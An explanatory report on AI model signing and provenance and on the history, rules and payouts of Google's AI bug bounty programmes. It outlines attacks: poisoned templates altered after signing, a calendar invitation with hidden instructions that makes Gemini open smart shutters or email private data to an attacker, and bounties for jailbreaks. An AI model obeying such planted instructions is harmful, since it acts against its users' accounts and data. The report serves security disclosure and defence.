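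Provenance has moved much more slowly. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, called the release "just the first step" and said signatures for datasets would follow. In June 2025 the same group turned the signature format into a standard, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, but postponed details such as the sources of training data. In September, CoSAI still listed signed provenance among the aims for future releases.

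In *Same same but also different*, a Google Cloud article, Chuvakin (2025) gave some of the reasons. Training often consists of improvised steps that nobody records in one place, and tools for tracking dataset versions are less mature than those for code. Developers also have to decide whether to record only the names of datasets or every item in them. Google had identified much the same gaps two years earlier.

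Among hosting sites, NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, has gone furthest in signing models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models there since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. It signs with a long-term key rather than through Sigstore's login system, and it instructs users to download the matching certificate from the catalogue's own servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could therefore deceive users by replacing both the model and the certificate, unless they already had a genuine copy of the certificate.

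Progress at Kaggle, Google's own site for sharing models, is harder to judge. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google and its partners "integrated" signing into Kaggle, but elsewhere calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In this design, Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is convenient and would probably lead to far more signatures than asking developers to run a tool themselves. However, it does not protect against tampering between training and upload. It also relies on the hosting site to sign honestly, even though one of Google's original reasons for signing was to discourage hosting sites from swapping models.

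On Hugging Face, publishers decide whether to sign their models. IBM began signing all versions of its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025. But the site's older system, in which publishers sign uploads with their own keys, had been used for fewer than 2% of models, according to research that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

A signature also protects users only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found in July 2026 that publishers such as NVIDIA were signing their models, but that enforcing the check at download "remains manual". Publishers may also sign only the weights and leave out the templates that accompany a model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these templates, which people often change after signing. Signing the whole package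 and checking it at the point of use would stop the attack, but this is rare on open hosting sites.

Even a careful user may have no signature from the model's maker to check, because the model they run is often not the one the maker signed. To run a large model on an ordinary computer, people usually download a quantized copy, whose weights someone has compressed by rounding. The compressed file has different hashes, so the maker's signature does not cover it. The person who made the copy could sign it, but this would not prove that they had compressed the original faithfully.

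Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most popular repositories of these compressed copies on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found usable files in 198. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to repeat it and confirm the result, partly because the file format has no place to record the software environment.

Unlike training, compression takes little computing power to repeat. The researchers tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information alone was not enough to recreate any of the standard 4-bit files they tested. After working out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding method, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested and made the model's predictions only about 0.06% worse.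 The most widely used compression software does not turn this setting on by default.

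## How was the programme received, and what did it pay for?

The press mostly welcomed the extension and repeated Google's account of it. TechRadar expected it to "benefit both developers and consumers". Security Boulevard's *Google Expands Bug Bounty Program to Find Generative AI Flaws* quoted Richardson and Hansen at length but no outside researcher.

Some reports raised topics that Google's posts didn't mention. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Vulnerability Rewards Program to include generative AI threats* (2023), for example, presented the extension as a response to criminals' growing use of AI and mentioned deepfake videos. The bounty was for attacks on Google's AI products, and a researcher who got one of them to make a deepfake in their own session would not have been paid.

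Crouse made a subtler mistake, writing that every participant had to show a "compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm", a phrase Google used only about adversarial perturbation. This probably misled few people, since Google wanted a plausible victim in most other categories too.

### Rival bounties

OpenAI and Microsoft offered bounties for flaws in their generative AI products before Google did. Security Boulevard pointed out that OpenAI had launched its programme in April 2023 and Microsoft had launched one for its Bing chatbot and image generator earlier in October.

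Microsoft offered rewards of $2,000 to $15,000 and OpenAI $200 to $20,000, according to Crouse. Google's rewards for AI-specific attacks probably ran from $100 to $13,337, a lower minimum and maximum than either rival's.

Google stood out for how precisely it described the attacks it would pay for. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Asana, which makes project-management software, had accepted reports of prompt injection since 2020, but Google and Microsoft were the first to state that they would accept reports of model theft, in 2023. OpenAI told researchers that security problems in its models were "not well suited for bug bounty programs" because it could not fix them directly.

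### The dispute over jailbreaks and false answers

The main objection to Google's rules is that Google paid nothing for reports of bias, hallucinations or jailbreaks. It had named bias and hallucinations as concerns, and the White House commitment had covered "unsafe behaviors". Crouse told readers that hallucinations did not qualify. SiliconANGLE and Security Boulevard repeated Google's concerns without mentioning that it wouldn't pay for reports about them.

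Google's choice was an ordinary one for the industry. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies' policies explicitly accepted or excluded each kind of AI flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
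| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, because only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws at all, but the pattern is clear enough. Companies readily accept reports of harms that security teams already recognise, such as a leak of customer data, and tend to refuse reports that the model says something harmful.

Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. Google was the company named most often in the discrimination cases, with 23% of mentions. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably overrepresents misinformation and misses security flaws that companies fix quietly. Still, the figures suggest that bias, which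 Google itself had named as a concern, was a real problem.

Piao and colleagues recommended that companies at least track such problems through a dedicated channel and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they did not ask companies to pay for these reports. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, argues that every major developer should pay for jailbreaks that give real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The post also objects to OpenAI's rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once.

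Google has given several reasons for refusing. Piao and colleagues quote it as saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that "fully mitigating" the problem "may be completely infeasible". In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn added a practical reason. They asked users to report harmful content through each product's feedback button because it records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and correct it through "long-term, model-wide safety training".

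A good argument against paying for each jailbreak is that blocking one prompt does little about the others. An engineer can close a hole in a website after a single report, but a model that gives one bad answer will usually give thousands of similar ones. The feedback button may therefore be more useful to Google, although it gives a skilled researcher no financial reason to spend a week looking for a serious flaw.

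The argument applies less strongly to a narrow bounty for the most dangerous jailbreaks. According to the forum post, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for a new technique that got its model to answer a set list of harmful questions about biology. OpenAI was offering $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that worked on all five of its biological safety questions. Both companies accepted only approved applicants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A fixed list of questions makes a successful attack easy to recognise, and the application process keeps out trivial reports.

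Anthropic's bounty also tested a specific system, its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Engineers can improve these filters without solving the whole problem of jailbreaks. Google could presumably run a similar contest, but at the time of the post it still paid nothing for jailbreaks, however dangerous the information they produced.

However, the post reports that OpenAI's separate public programme for harmful behaviour by AI agents had rewarded only six findings since July 2025, with recent rewards averaging $250. The author thought this was most likely because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggested that too few researchers knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly.

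### What Google paid

Google has published several totals for its AI bounties:

| Period or event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live hacking event, 2023 | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| First year of the AI bounty | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
| Live hacking event in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| All AI rewards up to 6 October 2025 | Not given | Over $430,000 | Unknown |
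| AI programme, 2025 | Not given | Over $890,000 | Unknown |

The live events are part of bugSWAT, a series to which Google invites selected researchers. In its review of 2023, Google gave no date for that year's event on language models, but listed the Bard data leak among the discoveries. Rehberger had reported that leak on 19 September, more than a month before Google published its table. So at least one of the 35 reports, and probably most of them, came before the October rules. The event may well have been the hackathon that Google ran alongside DEF CON in August.

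The review also mentions "We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000", a write-up by three researchers. If the title is accurate and the whole sum came from the event, the three earned more than half of the event's rewards.

The first-year figures come from Google's review of 2024, in which the company reported that one in six of the 150 reports (about 25) led to "key improvements". The low average suggests that many of the 150 earned nothing. If Google had paid only for those 25, the average would be about $2,200, close to that of the 2023 event. In the same review, Google repeats the 2023 event's figures of 35 reports and $87,000 and names the same two discoveries, so a reader could easily mistake them for the results of a second event or of the October rules, which came later.

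The totals are also inconsistent. The two events and the first year come to at least $542,000, yet Google put all its AI rewards up to October 2025 at "over $430,000". Without the 2023 event, the sum is still $455,000. The Tokyo total may have included rewards for ordinary software flaws that Google did not class as AI-related, or the panel may have settled some of the Tokyo rewards after October. Google gave no breakdown that would explain the difference.

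SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes $890,000 of that year's rewards to the AI VRP, the separate AI programme that Google launched only in October. But the article also lists $482,000 in "non-AI rewards" under the Abuse VRP, so Google had evidently separated that programme's AI rewards from the rest. The $890,000 therefore probably covers AI rewards for the whole year, including Tokyo.

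If so, and if $430,000 was everything Google had paid by early October, it must have paid at least about $460,000 in the last three months of the year. This is possible, since the new programme had higher rewards and an event in Mexico City that October led to 107 reports and $566,000 in rewards. However, Google noted that the event covered Android and cloud services as well as AI. It is at least as likely that Google counted the two totals differently.

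By any of these counts, AI was a small part of Google's bounties. The $890,000 was about 5% of the $17.1 million that Google paid in 2025. Chrome accounted for more than $3.7 million and cloud services for $3.5 million. AI's true share was probably somewhat higher, because other programmes also covered it. Google added rewards for flaws in Chrome's AI features that year, and it paid researchers for finding weaknesses in the versions of Gemini that run on Android phones.

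Google paid out about 16 times as much in 2025 as it reported for the first year. Richardson and Hansen had predicted that published rules would lead researchers to send in more bugs, but these figures are weak evidence for that, because so much of the money was paid at invitation-only events. At one event in Tokyo, researchers earned about seven times as much as everyone who sent in ordinary reports during the first year combined. The increase may have come more from Google choosing skilled people and giving them a reason to concentrate on AI than from the table it published in October 2023.

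### The programme that replaced the 2023 rules

Google launched the AI VRP on 6 October 2025 and moved the AI criteria out of the Abuse VRP. TechRadar reported that two Google security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, called the earlier arrangement "a huge success". They also admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", though clarifying it had been one of the main purposes of the 2023 table.

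The new rules sort flaws by the harm they cause, whereas the 2023 table had sorted them mostly by technique. There are eight categories:

- rogue actions, which change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security
- leaks of sensitive data without the user's approval
- phishing through web code that an attacker plants on a Google site, where other users see it without a warning
- theft of a model's parameters
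- lasting manipulation of what another user's AI system remembers or relies on
- bypassing access controls to obtain less sensitive data
- using paid or restricted features without authorisation
- lasting denial of service to other users

A flaw counts as an AI issue only if interacting with a language model or other generative system is "an integral part" of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. If someone breaks into a chatbot's server without using the chatbot, the flaw presumably belongs to one of Google's other programmes.

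The reward also depends on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three tiers. The flagship tier includes Google Search, the Gemini apps and core office products such as Gmail and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, a tool for developers, and Jules, a coding agent. Most of Google's other AI features are in the third tier. Reports of rogue actions can earn up to $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one. Reports of sensitive data leaks can earn up to $15,000 in either of these tiers and $10,000 in the third. Bonuses for unusually good or novel reports can raise the highest reward to $30,000.

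An attacker might send someone a calendar invitation with hidden instructions, which Gemini follows when the victim asks about the day's appointments. If the instructions make Gemini open the victim's smart shutters, the flaw is a rogue action in a flagship product, and whoever reports it could earn $20,000 before any bonus. If the same technique makes Gemini send private emails to the attacker, the flaw is a data leak worth up to $15,000. Under the 2023 rules, the maximum reward for either was probably $13,337.

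Most of the 2023 categories survive only where they lead to one of the listed harms:

| 2023 category | Treatment under the AI VRP |
|---|---|
| Hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account | Rogue actions, up to $20,000 |
| Injections into tools that make decisions about people | No category of their own |
| Extraction of sensitive initial instructions | No category of its own |
| Training data extraction | Probably a data leak, if it exposes someone's private data |
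| Backdoors and data poisoning | Probably rogue actions, if they change a victim's account or data |
| Adversarial perturbation | No category of its own |
| Model theft | Still listed, up to $5,000 |
| Jailbreaks, hallucinations and copyright complaints | Still out of scope |

Google can still reward other security or abuse issues at its discretion, so a researcher who defeats Gmail's spam filter with altered inputs might be paid. But Google no longer promises this in its published rules.

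Google wrote in 2023 that it placed "a high priority" on protecting its models, but it offers little for reports of model theft. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives the top reward as $5,000, a quarter of what a rogue action can earn. Google also still requires the theft of "complete, detailed, and confidential" parameters, so a partial extraction like the one Carlini and colleagues carried out would probably still not qualify. The low reward makes sense if the programme mainly aims to protect users, who lose little directly when someone copies a model, but it is a poor incentive for such difficult work.

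Some coverage confused the programme's rules on prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that prompt injections were out of scope, along with jailbreaks. But the qualifying bugs include injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account, according to *Google*, an article on the German technology site heise. Most likely, Google excludes injections that only produce bad content and rewards those that cause a listed harm.

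A single panel now reviews each report and pays the highest amount available under either the security or the abuse table, so researchers no longer lose money because Google classifies a flaw as abuse.

Google's separate open-source bounty stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026 after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid, and Google promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause did not affect supply-chain reports or anything already submitted (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google encouraged researchers to use its other bounties, which include the AI VRP.
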